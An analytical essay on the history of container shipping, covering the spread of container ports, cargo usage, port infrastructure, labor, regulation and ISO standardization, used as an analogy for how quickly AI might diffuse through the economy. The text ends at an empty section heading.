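# What container shipping suggests about how fast AI will spread: infrastructure, standards and labor agreements

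## What is containerization, and how fast did it spread?

Containerization is the system of shipping goods in standard metal boxes that stay shut from the factory to the warehouse as they move between trucks, ships and trains. The system also includes purpose-built ships, dockside cranes, paved storage yards, truck chassis and rail cars. It began commercially in the United States in 1956, and within about 25 years nearly every trading country had a port that could handle containers. It displaced breakbulk shipping, the older way of moving general cargo (packed goods such as shoes, blouses or machine parts), in which dockworkers loaded each carton, sack and barrel by hand, sling and forklift. Oil, ore and grain mostly did not move into containers and still travel loose in specialized ships.

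### One shipment, two ways

Around 1950, a manufacturer sending cartons overseas loaded them into a truck or rail car at the plant. Francis Ebel describes the next steps in the National Research Council's *Case Studies in Maritime Innovation* (1978). At the port, workers unloaded the cartons and put them in a shed on the pier to wait for a ship. In some ports, a barge first had to carry them across from the railhead. Longshoremen, the dockworkers who load and unload ships, then hoisted the goods aboard in small lots and packed them into the hold. Packing took skill because the gang had to brace and separate different customers' goods with timber. They also had to keep cargo for the first port from lying under cargo for the second, since every layer came out through the same hatch. After the voyage, the sequence ran in reverse. Not counting moves in and out of sheds, workers loaded or unloaded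 each carton six times.

The ship stayed at the pier throughout. A cargo ship typically spent as much time in port as at sea, according to the maritime historian Brian Cudahy in TR News (2006). Sailing dates were unreliable, so shippers delivered goods days or weeks early, which left them exposed to theft and weather for longer. One steamship executive estimated that moving cargo the last 1,000 feet, from the street into the hold, cost the company more than carrying it across the ocean. Ebel put port costs at 60% or more of the total, depending on the route. A ship in port earns nothing while its owner keeps paying for crew and capital, so slow loading cost far more than the longshoremen's wages. Longshore labor costs also rose 118% between 1947 and 1959, while productivity fell.

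In *The Box*, the economist Marc Levinson follows 25 tons of coffeemakers by container from a factory in Malaysia to a warehouse in Ohio. The factory fills the container, and a ship carries it 9,000 miles to Los Angeles in 23 days. There a crane operator lowers a steel frame that locks onto the four top corners of the box, lifts it off the ship and sets it on a vehicle on the dock. Each crane moves 30 or 40 boxes an hour. A day later the container is on a train to Chicago, and from there a truck takes it to Cincinnati. The 11,000-mile trip can take as little as 28 days, probably without anyone opening the box on the way. This is the mature system, in which computers coordinate the yard, and container shipping was not this smooth in 1956.

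The container removed the four handlings in the middle, the hand-packing of the hold and most of the ship's wait. Cargo still had to be packed and unpacked, but this work moved to factories and warehouses, and the dock needed much less labor. Rosenstein (2000), in *The Rise of Maritime Containerization in the Port of Oakland*, reports that unloading a ship had taken three teams of 26 longshoremen more than a week, while the new method took eight men, often for a single eight-hour shift. If the old teams worked one shift a day for five days, the job fell from 390 worker-shifts to eight. Ebel called a thirtyfold gain in cargo-handling productivity a conservative estimate.

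### Ten slow years, then a rush

Containers were already in use before 1956. After the Second World War the US Army started shipping supplies in steel boxes called Conex containers, mainly to protect the contents, and by 1965 the Army and Air Force together owned about 100,000. Malcom McLean, the owner of a North Carolina trucking company, started the commercial system. He bought a small steamship line and had a tanker, the *Ideal X*, fitted with a raised deck for truck bodies. It left Newark with 58 of them on April 26, 1956 and reached Houston five or six days later (accounts differ), where trucks hauled them away. In October 1957 McLean's *Gateway City* sailed with room for 226 boxes, stacked in racks below deck and again on top, as container ships still carry them. Matson Navigation began carrying containers between California and Hawaii in 1958.

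These were domestic routes. Grace Line tried shipping containers to Venezuela in the early 1960s, but dockworkers there refused to handle them. Other lines in foreign trade made little effort to adopt containers. American lines that received government subsidies could see McLean's ships turning around in hours, but they kept ordering conventional breakbulk ships. They contracted for about 130 new cargo ships between 1958 and 1965, and all but one class of four were breakbulk designs, according to the National Research Council study.

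The change came in April 1966, when McLean's line, by then called Sea-Land, sent the *Fairland* from Port Newark to the Channel ports of Europe and opened a weekly service. United States Lines, the dominant American operator on the North Atlantic, had five breakbulk ships under construction and ordered them redesigned as container ships. It received them in 1968, two years after Sea-Land's service began. From 1966 until at least 1977, no subsidized American line ordered another conventional breakbulk ship. In 1967, international negotiators approved a standard container, and full container ships began supplying US forces in Vietnam. *Shipping Productivity*, a study of American container carriers, estimated that containerized service in international trade grew about 140% from 1969 through 1972. By 1978 the world fleet had more than 500 full container ships and about 1.5 million containers.

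### Terms, and why AI comes into it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention, and its speed can be measured by adoption or by usage. Adoption is the first purchase or installation, so a country adopts containers when it opens its first container port. Usage is the share of the relevant work done with the technology, in this case the share of general cargo that moves in containers. The two can differ widely. A complement is something else a technology needs to deliver its benefits, whether physical, like a crane, or organizational, like a new work procedure or a labor contract.

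People compare AI with earlier technologies because they disagree about how quickly better AI will change the economy, and nobody has yet seen that process from start to finish. The dispute is about takeoff, which can mean a period of rapidly accelerating AI capability (a capability takeoff) or of rapidly accelerating economic growth caused by AI (an economic takeoff). An economic takeoff might follow a capability takeoff within a year or two, or it might lag by decades while firms rebuild their operations and utilities build power lines. People who expect a lag point to electricity, computers and containers, whose gains had to wait for complementary changes like these. Those who expect growth to follow quickly answer that software can be copied at almost no cost and that, unlike a container, a sufficiently capable AI could help design and install its own complements. The container is a useful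 case because the box itself was easy to build, so something else must have slowed its spread.

### Ports came quickly, cargo slowly

Gisela Rua, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, measured adoption and usage separately in *Diffusion of Containerization* (2014). For adoption, she used shipping yearbooks to record the year each of 145 countries first had a port with working container facilities. For usage, she collected tonnages at 684 ports in 127 countries and calculated the containerized share of general cargo. The data cover 1956 to 2008, but most ports did not report containers separately until after 1969, and about 7% of the country-level figures rest partly on her estimates for missing data.

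Containers reached half the countries in about 20 years, and by 1983 almost 90% of countries had a container port. Trucks took 35 years to reach half, air freight 42, cars 44 and freight railways 79, according to estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that Rua uses for comparison.

This comparison favors the container because one equipped port is enough to count a whole country as an adopter, and the trucks, railways and shipping lanes that fed the port already existed. But the 20 years include a decade in which containers barely spread beyond the United States. At the end of 1965 only the United States and Australia had container ports, and both used them for domestic trade. Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom followed in 1966. By 1977, 68 countries had them, so half the countries had adopted within roughly ten years of the first Atlantic service. Not all the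 early adopters were rich. Nigeria had a container port in 1967, Peru in 1969, Ecuador and Ivory Coast in 1970, and India, Colombia and the Philippines in 1971. These countries all traded heavily with the first adopters.

Container use lagged well behind the building of ports. In Rua's series, it took off only after half the countries had built a container port, rising slowly through the 1970s and faster from the end of that decade. Even in 2012, according to United Nations figures that she cites, containers carried 65% of the world's non-bulk dry cargo. *Diffusion Cycle of Containerization*, a summary of the technology's phases, dates the acceleration earlier, to the early 1970s, and peak growth to around the 1990s.

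The gap is visible where container shipping began. *Why Containerization Didn't Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman 2021) gives container shares for the Port of New York and New Jersey, where the *Ideal X* had sailed from, and for the US Pacific coast. The two areas together handled 70% of American container traffic. The table compares these shares with the number of countries that had adopted containers, based on Rua's list of adoption years. The count omits the places, mostly small territories, that her estimates exclude.

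| Year | Countries with a container port, from Rua's list | Share of general cargo in containers, from Bridgman |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 9 | 14% at New York/New Jersey |
| 1969 | 22 | 17% on the US Pacific coast |
| 1970 | 31 | 31% at New York/New Jersey |
| 1973 | 43 | 37% on the US Pacific coast |

So fourteen years after the first voyage, more than two thirds of the general cargo at the port where it all began still moved the old way. (Lower freight rates came later still, by Bridgman's account.)

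He gives a container share of 37% for Pacific ports in 1973, but then writes that over 70% of Pacific coast general cargo was already in containers by 1974. These figures can hardly both be right on the same definition, because the share had taken four years to rise from 17% to 37% and would have had to almost double in the next year. He does not comment on the jump. His chart of the series ends in 1976 and has a scale running up to 80%, which is consistent with a share above 70% at some point by then but does not show when. One of the two numbers probably has the wrong year. The share at Pacific ports can safely be said to have risen from about a sixth in 1969 to a large majority by the mid-1970s, but the exact path between is uncertain.

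Rosenstein cites a 1971 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that essentially all containerizable cargo on the transatlantic route already went in containers, only five years after the first sailing. This seems to contradict the evidence that containers spread slowly. New York, which had a large transatlantic business, shipped only 31% of its general cargo in containers the year before. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition of "containerizable". If the term covers only goods that fit neatly in containers and were profitable to ship that way in 1971, the share will be near 100% almost by definition. Rua follows the later industry practice and counts all general cargo as containerizable. The Atlantic was also the busiest route between rich countries that had just built ports, while New York's total included ships going everywhere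 else, so container use could have been nearly complete on the Atlantic route but much lower across the port as a whole.

### Why cargo lagged behind ports

Rua explains the gap with a model in which firms and countries make separate decisions.

An exporter can ship breakbulk or, if both ends of the route have a container port, by container. Containers are cheaper per unit. The Port of New York Authority estimated that shipping beer from Newark to Miami would cost $4 a ton by breakbulk and 25 cents by container. But containers have a higher fixed cost, which a firm pays however much it ships, so only firms with enough volume switch. In a hypothetical case where containers save $20 a ton and add $100,000 a year in fixed costs, a firm should switch if it ships more than 5,000 tons a year. If the added fixed cost fell to $20,000, the threshold would drop to 1,000 tons and more small exporters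 would switch.

In the model, firms differ in productivity, and more productive firms export more. Simplifying Rua's notation, a firm chooses containers once its productivity index passes the cutoff

φ* = (F_c − F_b) / [B × (s_c − s_b)]

F_c and F_b are the fixed costs of exporting by container and by breakbulk, and B grows with the size of the destination market. The terms s_c and s_b measure how cheap each method is per unit. Each equals τ^(1−ε), where τ is the number of units a firm must send by that method for one to arrive (the lost units represent the freight cost) and ε, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch between products. As F_c falls toward F_b, the numerator shrinks and the cutoff falls, so less productive exporters also start using containers.

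Using containers carried a fixed cost in the early years. Sea-Land used 35-foot boxes and Matson 24-foot ones, so a firm that dealt with both lines had to manage two incompatible kinds. Customers had to return empty containers quickly, then wait a day or more for the same line to bring another empty one. Carriers took only full containers, so small manufacturers had to hold stock until they could fill one. These problems eased at different rates. The 1967 standard helped with the incompatible sizes. Container-leasing companies multiplied after the 1970s, and in the 1980s carriers began to offer limited and expensive services for loads smaller than a full box. Barcode scanners, computerized logistics and competition among logistics suppliers also lowered the fixed cost.

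In the model, a country's transport sector builds a container port when the present value of the fees it expects to collect, minus running costs, exceeds the cost of construction. Trade with another country brings in fees only if that country already has a container port. Each country that builds therefore makes building more attractive for its trading partners, and this network effect causes adoption to start slowly and then speed up sharply. The United States could build first, without partners, because its domestic trade was large enough to pay for the port.

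The gap arises because a country builds a container port for the traffic it expects over many years, while a firm switches to containers when doing so is profitable now. The port therefore opens with a few big exporters using it, and others join as the fixed cost falls.

### How well the model survives testing

Rua first analyzes container usage, with 1,643 yearly observations from 74 countries. The regression relates the logged share of a country's general cargo shipped in containers to the country's own railways, paved roads and income, and to the characteristics of its trading partners that have container ports. Each country has its own baseline, so the estimates come largely from changes within countries over time.

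The network effect is strong. A rise of one standard deviation in the trade-weighted share of partners with container ports, about 36 percentage points, goes with a rise of over 210% in the share of cargo shipped in containers, roughly a tripling. The effect is about three times as large in poorer countries as in richer ones. It made no detectable difference how many ports those partners had, or whether they were neighbors or had former colonial ties.

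A country's trading partners might build container ports because they expect it to start using containers, which would reverse the causation. Rua reran the estimate using the network as it stood five years earlier, then without the countries that dominate world trade, then without those that adopted before the 1970s. The effect stayed statistically significant each time, although the coefficient fell from 3.2 to 1.2 with the five-year lag. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size is much less certain.

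Fixed costs are harder to test because nobody recorded them. Rua uses the length of a country's railways instead, reasoning that firms can switch to containers more cheaply where a box can continue inland by train. About 29,000 kilometers of extra track goes with a container share nearly 60% higher. The paper's abstract says container use increases with firms' fixed costs, but the results show the reverse. The average country in the sample had about 9,000 kilometers of line and the median country 2,000, so an ordinary country could not add 29,000. Among poorer countries alone, the estimate is too imprecise to count as a finding, and Rua finds no such link for paved roads, which ought to work the same way.

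Rua also tests what makes a country without a container port more likely to open one in a given year. This is the weaker half of the paper, with only 407 observations. A one-standard-deviation increase in the container traffic expected over the next 20 years makes adoption almost three times as likely, and a one-standard-deviation increase in income per person has about the same effect. Rua's text describes these as increases of 2% and 1%, but both variables are in logarithms, so they actually mean about seven times the expected traffic and 2.7 times the income. A country that does 10 percentage points more of its trade with the United States is almost twice as likely to adopt, but this result is significant only at the 10% level, and only after Rua drops the oil exporters. Expected traffic is no longer significant in the full sample once the equation includes trade with the early adopters.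 Rua also included measures of ethnic and linguistic division and of limits on the executive, as signs of how hard a government finds it to build things, but they have no clear effect.

The expectations in this test also rely on hindsight. Rua multiplied the container share predicted by the first regression by the general cargo trade that countries later had, which assumes that port planners in 1970 knew the trade figures for 1990.

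Neither equation includes crane prices, dockworkers' contract terms or the age of shipping fleets. The slow rise in container use fits a falling fixed cost for exporters, but it would also fit any other obstacle that gradually shrank during the 1970s and 1980s. The evidence that partners' ports mattered is much stronger than the evidence about which cost delayed exporters.

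## What had to be built and reorganized before containers paid off?

Rua's equations don't include the price of cranes or waterfront land, which port managers in the 1960s had to pay. An early draft of *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2016) cites prices from a 1977 trade survey of $1.75 million for a 30-ton crane and $250,000 to $300,000 for an acre of terminal. At those prices, a terminal with two cranes and 26 acres, the size Oakland agreed to build for Sea-Land in 1965, would cost $10 million to $11.3 million, about two thirds of it for land. The same draft puts American spending on ships, containers and port facilities at $7.5 billion between 1968 and 1973.

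McLean's first container service lost money, Levinson says in BackStory's *Segment from In Plain Sight*, an interview for a history program. He says McLean's real insight was that cranes, trucks, trains and ships had to work together at every port, not just at Newark and Houston. So it matters who paid for each piece and how long it took. The best record for one port is Rosenstein's thesis on Oakland, which draws on the port's own newsletters. Because Oakland succeeded, it probably moved faster than most ports.

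### Cranes and ships

Sea-Land got around the lack of port cranes by putting gantry cranes on its ships, which let them call at ports that had built almost nothing. The ships it sent to Oakland in 1962 each carried 474 boxes and could unload one box and load another in about four minutes. But the cranes needed constant maintenance and took up deck space. Matson ran its own terminals and put its cranes on shore from the start, and by the mid-1960s most of the industry was also using shore cranes.

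This shifted the cost from the shipping line to the port. Oakland's improvements for Sea-Land in 1962 cost $600,000. The 1965 terminal, with two shore cranes, cost $2.5 million. The port borrowed for such work by selling bonds, which it would repay from the rent. A long lease made the bonds easier to sell, but it needed federal approval, which came in January 1966 over the objections of San Francisco and Los Angeles.

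Carriers mostly paid for their own ships, and Sea-Land kept that cost down by converting old ones. Its *Oakland* of 1966 was a former troopship with a 165-foot section added in the middle. Federal shipbuilding subsidies encouraged the lines that received them to choose other designs. In 1959 the admiral in charge of military sea transport asked those lines to consider roll-on roll-off ships, which trucks and tanks can drive onto, because about a quarter of the Army's cargo had wheels or tracks. McLean's ships worked domestic routes and could not get the subsidy, so he was free to disregard the request.

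Once a shipping line decided to adopt containers, ships came quickly. A Japanese government team visited Oakland to study container handling in May 1966. Four Japanese lines signed a lease there in January 1968 and committed about $65 million to ships and containers, and the first Japanese container ship docked that September.

Fast cranes and bigger ships were each worth little without the other. A bigger breakbulk ship would have spent longer at the pier, so larger ships became worthwhile only with fast cranes. Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2024) calculate in *All aboard* that the average new container ship grew by 402% between 1960 and 1990.

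### Deep water and a great deal of land

Larger ships also sit lower in the water, so they need deeper channels. In the United States, the federal government pays to deepen the main shipping channels, and it works slowly. Oakland began lobbying in 1955 to go from 30 feet to 35. The Bureau of the Budget approved $4.7 million in March 1962, seven years later and before any digging had begun. The port first wanted the deeper channel for scrap-metal ships and later added container ships to its case.

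Land was the harder problem. Sea-Land's leased yard at Oakland grew from 6 acres in 1962 to 26 in 1965, about 41 in 1967 and 44 in 1968. Ducruet and colleagues measured old engineering maps and found that the port of Seattle's area quadrupled between 1961 and 1973, while the area used per unit of cargo almost doubled. Containers saved labor and ship time but took more land, because they arrive hundreds at a time, leave one truck at a time and have to be stored in between.

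Oakland had to fill in part of the bay to build its next expansion, the 7th Street Terminal, but the port had already used most of its credit on the airport. The new Bay Area Rapid Transit District needed a route for its trains and a place to dump the material dug from its tunnels. In exchange for the route, it agreed to dike 140 acres and fill them with 5.3 million cubic yards of that material. The Economic Development Administration, a federal agency trying to create jobs in a city where Washington feared riots, then provided $10.1 million and required repayment of only 40%, over 40 years. The plan was public by October 1965, and the terminal opened in September 1968.

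Three years is quick, and much of that speed was luck. Transit planners and a jobs program paid for a container port while pursuing other goals. The timing was lucky too. In September 1965 California set up a commission to control the filling of San Francisco Bay, and the port argued that its projects came first. By late 1968 the port had given up on the 1,000 acres of fill its planners had once wanted.

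### Rates, railroads and small shipments

American regulators reviewed carriers' rates, and a container that traveled by truck, train and ship fell under more than one regulator. The Interstate Commerce Commission covered trucks and railroads. One of its decisions in the 1930s more or less ended an earlier attempt at rail containers, and Rosenstein credits a 1956 court ruling against the Commission with making rail containers viable again. McLean could not get the Commission's approval to own both a truck line and a ship line, and sold the truck line in 1955.

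Shipping lines on the same route belonged to conferences, legal cartels that fixed rates. Members without container ships had reason to object to low container rates. The Federal Maritime Commission ruled that a through container service to inland Britain fell outside the conference's contracts, so container lines could negotiate their own rates. Rosenstein thinks containers would have come to Oakland much more slowly if this case or the lease case had gone the other way. He may be right, but he offers no comparison that could test this claim.

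Foreign governments could be a bigger obstacle. Matson negotiated for two years to run containers to South Korea, but the best terms it could get required it to bring in a tractor with every trailer. It gave up after six months.

Inland transport took longest to reorganize. McLean wanted one business that moved freight from door to door, but with the railroads he "lacked the power to turn his vision into reality" (*The Box*, quoted in Danny Reviews). Seguin (1971) wrote a dissertation on what was holding containers back in domestic surface freight, when some American ports expected to put as much as 90% of their cargo in containers. In 1990, 34 years after the *Ideal X* sailed, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Double Stack Container Systems* still advised that railroads might have to take "unaccustomed steps into marketing and customer service" to sell a reliable door-to-door service.

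Small exporters could not fill a container on their own. One answer was an inland warehouse where several firms' goods were packed into one container, so that they crossed the country as a full load and avoided the expensive rates for small lots. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) built a computer model for the Maritime Administration to decide where to put these warehouses. A NIST supplement estimated the potential traffic in the states it covered at 25 million pounds a day in 1964, or about 600 containers at 20 tons each. The need was therefore known about twenty years before carriers met it with their own part-load services. Container leasing, which spared shipping lines from buying every container they used, also came late.

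Shippers also had to change their habits. In *The Effects of Containerization on Great Lakes Ports*, a report from the late 1960s, Schenker estimated that a typical breakbulk export was handled 26 times between the factory and the overseas customer, and that door-to-door containers cut this to four or five. This is a much wider count than Ebel's six. But a firm saw those savings only if it packed the box itself and the customer could unpack it. Levi Strauss did, and its international manager expected to save several hundred thousand dollars a year in 1968, partly because the company could use the same cardboard boxes for domestic and foreign orders. Many firms would have struggled to work out such a figure. *Problems of Overseas Container Traffic*, an early paper, opens with the remark that everyone agrees containers are a "good thing" although nobody had yet put the advantages into numbers.

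Ships took about two years, a terminal about three, dredging roughly seven or more, and inland services decades. These timescales fit the delay between the opening of ports and the use of containers better than a shortage of cranes does.

### What one change at a time was worth

*The Box* reproduces John Eyre's estimate, from a 1964 paper, of what it cost around 1960 to send a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France.

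| Stage | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Freight to the US port city | $341 | 14% |
| Local freight near the port | $95 | 4% |
| Port costs | $1,163 | 49% |
| Ocean shipping | $581 | 24% |
| Inland freight in Europe | $206 | 9% |
| Total | $2,386 | 100% |

Port costs are two thirds of port and ocean costs combined. That share looks fairly typical, since it fits Ebel's estimate and the 60% to 70% that Schenker gives.

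To change the stages separately, we assume that the port costs split evenly between the two ends, and that a port with cranes and a yard handles an unopened box for a sixth of the old cost, which is about what Rosenstein reports. We also assume that the box has its own costs (rent, a chassis, the trip back empty) of $300 a voyage, a figure invented for illustration.

| What changes | Total | Against the old way |
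|---|---|---|
| Ocean shipping costs half as much, still breakbulk | $2,096 | −12% |
| Containers, but workers still pack and empty them at both piers | $2,686 | +13% |
| Containers, with cranes and a yard at the US port only | $2,201 | −8% |
| Containers, with cranes and yards at both ports | $1,717 | −28% |
| The same, and ocean shipping costs half as much | $1,426 | −40% |
| The same, and no local freight near the port | $1,331 | −44% |

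The second row understates the savings, since even a box packed on the pier would save some work in the hold, but the pattern does not depend much on the details. Equipping one port saves $485 on handling, most of which goes to the cost of the box. If the box cost more than $485 a trip, converting one port would make the shipment more expensive. Equipping the second port saves another $485 with no added box cost, so it is worth far more than equipping the first. The first row also favors breakbulk by halving the ocean cost, because the savings on a big ship depended on getting it out of port quickly.

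The result of an actual shipment was near the bottom of the table. The Army sent 56 electronic communications shelters in containers from Clifton, New Jersey, to Germany, saving four to twelve days and $31,746, which Schenker gives as half the cost. This was about as easy a case as possible because a single shipper was sending bulky equipment in one direction.

Ordinary exporters did worse. In a comparison of breakbulk and container exports, US Department of Agriculture researchers found that the time gained with containers was usually lost to delays elsewhere along the route. The breakbulk shipments also went on foreign non-conference ships, which charged 20% to 25% less than conference lines. Exporters who stayed with breakbulk may therefore have had good reason to do so.

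### The Army as a customer

The Vietnam War gave Sea-Land guaranteed cargo, which most container lines lacked in the 1960s. In June 1967 it began carrying military supplies from Oakland to Da Nang under a multi-year contract. That December it finished its own container terminal at Cam Ranh Bay, so it had equipped ports at both ends. Oakland used the new traffic to support a bond issue and spent part of the money on a third crane for Sea-Land.

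Sea-Land's ships had almost nothing to carry home from Vietnam, so the company sent them by way of Japan. From December 1968 it ran a container service every six days from Yokohama to Seattle and Oakland. Military freight had already paid for the westbound trip, so the Japanese exports had to cover only the remaining costs. This made the new route easier to open, and no rival without a military contract could do the same.

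Sea-Land's Atlantic service, Matson's agreement to move to Oakland and the Japanese survey team's visit all came in April and May of 1966, more than a year before the first container ship left for Da Nang. Levinson (2016) therefore seems to overstate the war's role in *The World the Box Made*, the opening chapter of *The Box*, when he treats McLean's success in Vietnam as what finally persuaded the world. The war sped up the Pacific side and helped Sea-Land pay for it, but it also slowed it slightly. In March 1966 the White House froze large federal grants because of war inflation, which delayed Oakland's terminal money by about a month. Across the bay, war cargo was a large part of what kept San Francisco's old piers busy, according to Carlsson in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*.

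### Across the harbor and across the bay

San Francisco had the older and much larger port. Its finger piers, which were long and narrow, suited ships that unloaded into sheds, and the city was directly behind them. Oakland had direct rail and road lines and room for yards, and it bought cranes. By 1964, Oakland and neighboring Alameda already handled almost 60% of the Bay Area's domestic general cargo, while the area's total was falling. By the mid-1970s, Carlsson writes, San Francisco's waterfront was largely abandoned.

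Space and transport links are a better explanation for the work going to Oakland than the longshore union's 1960 agreement to accept machinery, which Carlsson blames. The agreement can hardly explain the move, because it covered both sides of the bay. Until 1965 a gang cost more to hire in Oakland, because employers had to pay the men for traveling from the hiring hall in San Francisco.

New York's move was even shorter. The piers of Manhattan and Brooklyn had no room behind them for a paved yard, as Make Tech Easier notes in a short history, but Port Newark did. In 1962 Sea-Land moved into a new $19 million facility next door, at Port Elizabeth. Most railroads from the west already ended on the New Jersey shore. The move doesn't show up in statistics for the whole port, because the cargo stayed in the same harbor even though the jobs and land it needed were now in New Jersey.

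It is hard to tell whether containers made places grow or just went to places that were already growing. Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018) address this problem in *The Local Impact of Containerization* by using the depth of ports before containers existed. In the 1950s few ships needed more than about 30 feet of water, so a very deep harbor gave a port no particular advantage. Later, that depth made the port cheaper to convert to containers. If depth affected a county only by bringing container ships, comparing counties near very deep ports with otherwise similar counties isolates the effect of containers.

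They find that counties near container ports grew an additional 70% from 1950 to 2010. The gains were mostly in counties that started with few people and little manufacturing, as one would expect of a technology that needs so much land. The comparison cannot show how much of this growth was new to the country, because a warehouse that moves from a distant county to one near a port widens the gap between them without adding to national growth. They note this limitation in the 2016 draft.

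Ducruet and colleagues run a similar test on 553 port cities around the world and get a different answer. They count ship movements in the first week of May each year and measure natural depth from maps of the seabed three to five kilometers from each port. Deeper ports gained ships only from 1970 onward, so the method seems to work. The gain was smaller where sea, wetland or steep slopes left little land to build on. But the estimated effect of the extra shipping on city population between 1950 and 1990 is almost exactly zero.

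Their explanation is that a port takes land that homes and other businesses could use, and brings trucks, noise and dirty air. These drawbacks can cancel the benefit of cheaper trade. Within cities, the new terminals opened on average nine kilometers farther from the center than the old ones.

The estimate of zero is imprecise, and its margin of error would still allow a tenfold increase in shipping to go with a population increase of about 40%. Counting ships also leaves out how much bigger they became. The two papers may not disagree, since one measures counties across the United States, many of them nearly empty in 1950, and the other measures established port cities, only 40 of them American. Ducruet and colleagues point out that both papers find larger gains where land was plentiful.

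They also build a model of world trade, in which containers raised world welfare by 3.4% after subtracting local costs. The extra land that ports took up cost 0.28% of world GDP and reduced the gains by about 8%. These estimates depend on the model, and nobody can check them against a world without containers. They suggest that land was a modest cost for the world as a whole, even though it determined which side of the bay got the port.

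## Why did it take years to agree on one container?

A port needed to know the size of the boxes it would handle before it could order cranes or lay out a yard, and in the late 1950s the size depended on the shipping line. Sea-Land used 35-foot boxes because every American state then allowed trailers of that length on its roads. Matson used 24-foot boxes on its Hawaii route. Each line had equipment to fit its own boxes and kept them within its own system, so neither gained much from using the same size as the other.

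The mismatch between shipping lines' containers hurt customers. A factory that packed its goods in one line's container had to wait for that line's ship and could send them only to ports the line served. In *The Now-Ubiquitous Shipping Container Was an Idea Before Its Time*, Levinson (2017) considers the variety of containers the biggest barrier to the growth of container shipping, ahead of union opposition. The US Navy also worried that in a war it might have to supply troops with incompatible ships and containers. American transport companies began talks on a common container in 1958 at the Navy's urging.

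### Choosing the lengths

The American Standards Association, now the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), ran the talks through its MH-5 committee. Egyedi's *The Standardized Container* reconstructs the talks from participants' recollections and a Swedish archive of committee papers. The committee easily agreed on a width of 8 feet, the limit under road rules, and settled on a height of 8 feet in 1959. For length it had three proposals, each pairing a full-size box with one about half as long. The 12- and 24-foot pair suited Matson and other West Coast operators, and the 17- and 35-foot pair suited Sea-Land. The 20- and 40-foot pair came from the railroads, which could not run boxcars longer than 40 feet.

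In 1959 several states began allowing 40-foot trailers. That removed the main argument for 35-foot containers, and the committee dropped that length. In 1961 it settled on lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, so that two 20-foot containers could take the place of one 40-foot container. Neither Sea-Land nor Matson, which together still carried 70% of American container traffic in 1965, used any of these lengths.

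The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, set up a container committee in 1961 at the Americans' suggestion. The committee decided early on to specify what a container had to fit and withstand but let manufacturers choose the material. This ended an argument between Americans who wanted aluminum and Europeans who wanted steel. *Impact of Containerization on Ocean Transportation* (Germane, 1967) gives an example of why the decision was wise. Container builders had started using plastic-coated plywood for the walls because it was cheap and unskilled workers could repair it. A rule about wall materials would have held back the use of plywood.

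The European railways proposed a smaller container that they already had. The committee surveyed vehicle size limits in different countries and found that American road rules were stricter than European ones, so a box legal in the United States would be legal in most other places. It accepted the American sizes in 1962.

A year later the Dutch asked for a width of 2,500 millimeters instead of 8 feet (2,438 millimeters), and most of western Europe backed them. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept the extra 62 millimeters only if no box was longer than 30 feet. The Europeans expected cargo to grow and wanted the 40-foot box, so they gave up the width. This became a problem when they began loading containers with pallets, because two pallets side by side needed about 2,460 millimeters inside the box. European truckers and railways ended up using a separate, wider box, the swap body,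 for inland freight.

### The corner fitting

A crane also has to grip the box, which it does at the corner fittings, hollow steel castings with holes in them. A twistlock, a pin with a head that turns, goes into the hole and locks. Keith Tantlinger designed a fitting and twistlock for Sea-Land in 1955, but Sea-Land held the patent, and the committee did not want a national standard that belonged to one company. The committee rejected an alternative from the National Castings Company as unproven and too expensive.

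Tantlinger had by then left Sea-Land for a trailer manufacturer and was chairing the group that had to choose. He asked Sea-Land to release the patent, and it agreed in a letter of January 29, 1963, even though the committee had already refused the company's 35-foot container length. The letter came less than five years after the American talks began, although Levinson writes that the negotiators turned to McLean after a decade of fruitless bargaining. The arguments continued after the letter, and Tantlinger later called the process a "dog fight". The Americans still had no agreed fitting to present to the ISO committee in Hamburg in 1964, so Tantlinger described a modified Sea-Land design and handed out half-scale models. The ISO committee accepted the design unanimously at The Hague in 1965.

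Then engineers found the corner fitting too weak. Muller, the chief American delegate, explains in *The Impact of Container Standards on Integrated Transportation* (1967) that the international group had added two requirements. Workers had to be able to lift a 40-foot box weighing 30 long tons by its bottom corners, with slings at only 30 degrees from the horizontal. At that angle the pull on each corner is 15 long tons, twice what it would be with vertical slings. The fittings also had to withstand the lashings that hold stacked boxes on a ship's deck.

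An ISO group meeting in Genoa in October 1966 asked for thicker castings. The Americans thought a fitting proven on their domestic services should be good enough, but European experts considered domestic experience irrelevant at sea, according to Commercial Motor's question-and-answer column *Why is it taking so long to obtain international* (1967). By February 15, 1967, the Americans had withdrawn their published standard, partly because of the weak fittings. ISO approved a version of Tantlinger's design that June, according to ANSI's obituary of him (2011).

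### What was settled when

Two ISO standards, *Dimensions and Ratings of Freight Containers* (1968) and *Specification of Corner Fittings for Series 1 Freight Containers* (1970), open with short histories. The sequence below combines those histories with the accounts above.

| Year | Sizes | Corner fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | US committee chooses 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet | |
| 1962 | ISO committee accepts 10, 20 and 40 feet | |
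| 1963 | ISO committee adds 30 feet and two small sizes | Sea-Land releases its patent |
| 1964 | ISO committee adopts a draft | No agreed US design |
| 1965 | ISO sends the draft to member countries | ISO committee accepts a design |
| 1966 | | ISO engineers ask for a stronger one |
| 1967 | | ISO approves the redesign |
| 1968 | ISO publishes the sizes | ISO sends the draft to member countries |
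| 1970 | ISO adds a height of 8 feet 6 inches | ISO publishes the fitting |

Rua dates the standard to 1967, after six years of talks, which matches the time from the founding of the ISO committee to the approval of the redesigned fitting. The Australian National Maritime Museum's *Setting the standard* (2018) describes the bargaining as over by 1966. That date is harder to defend because the fitting was sent back for redesign that October. A shipowner who needed only the length of a standard box could have had a good idea of it by 1962 and a formal draft by 1964, but a crane builder, who also needed the design of the fitting, had to wait until 1967.

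Twenty countries approved the sizes, but France, Ireland, Poland, the Soviet Union and Australia, an early adopter of containers, opposed them. France and Britain opposed the final fitting. Britain had announced its own version in December 1967, in Commercial Motor's *New Standards Set for Freight Containers*, though the voting record does not include its reasons for opposing the final one.

### Why a shipping line might wait

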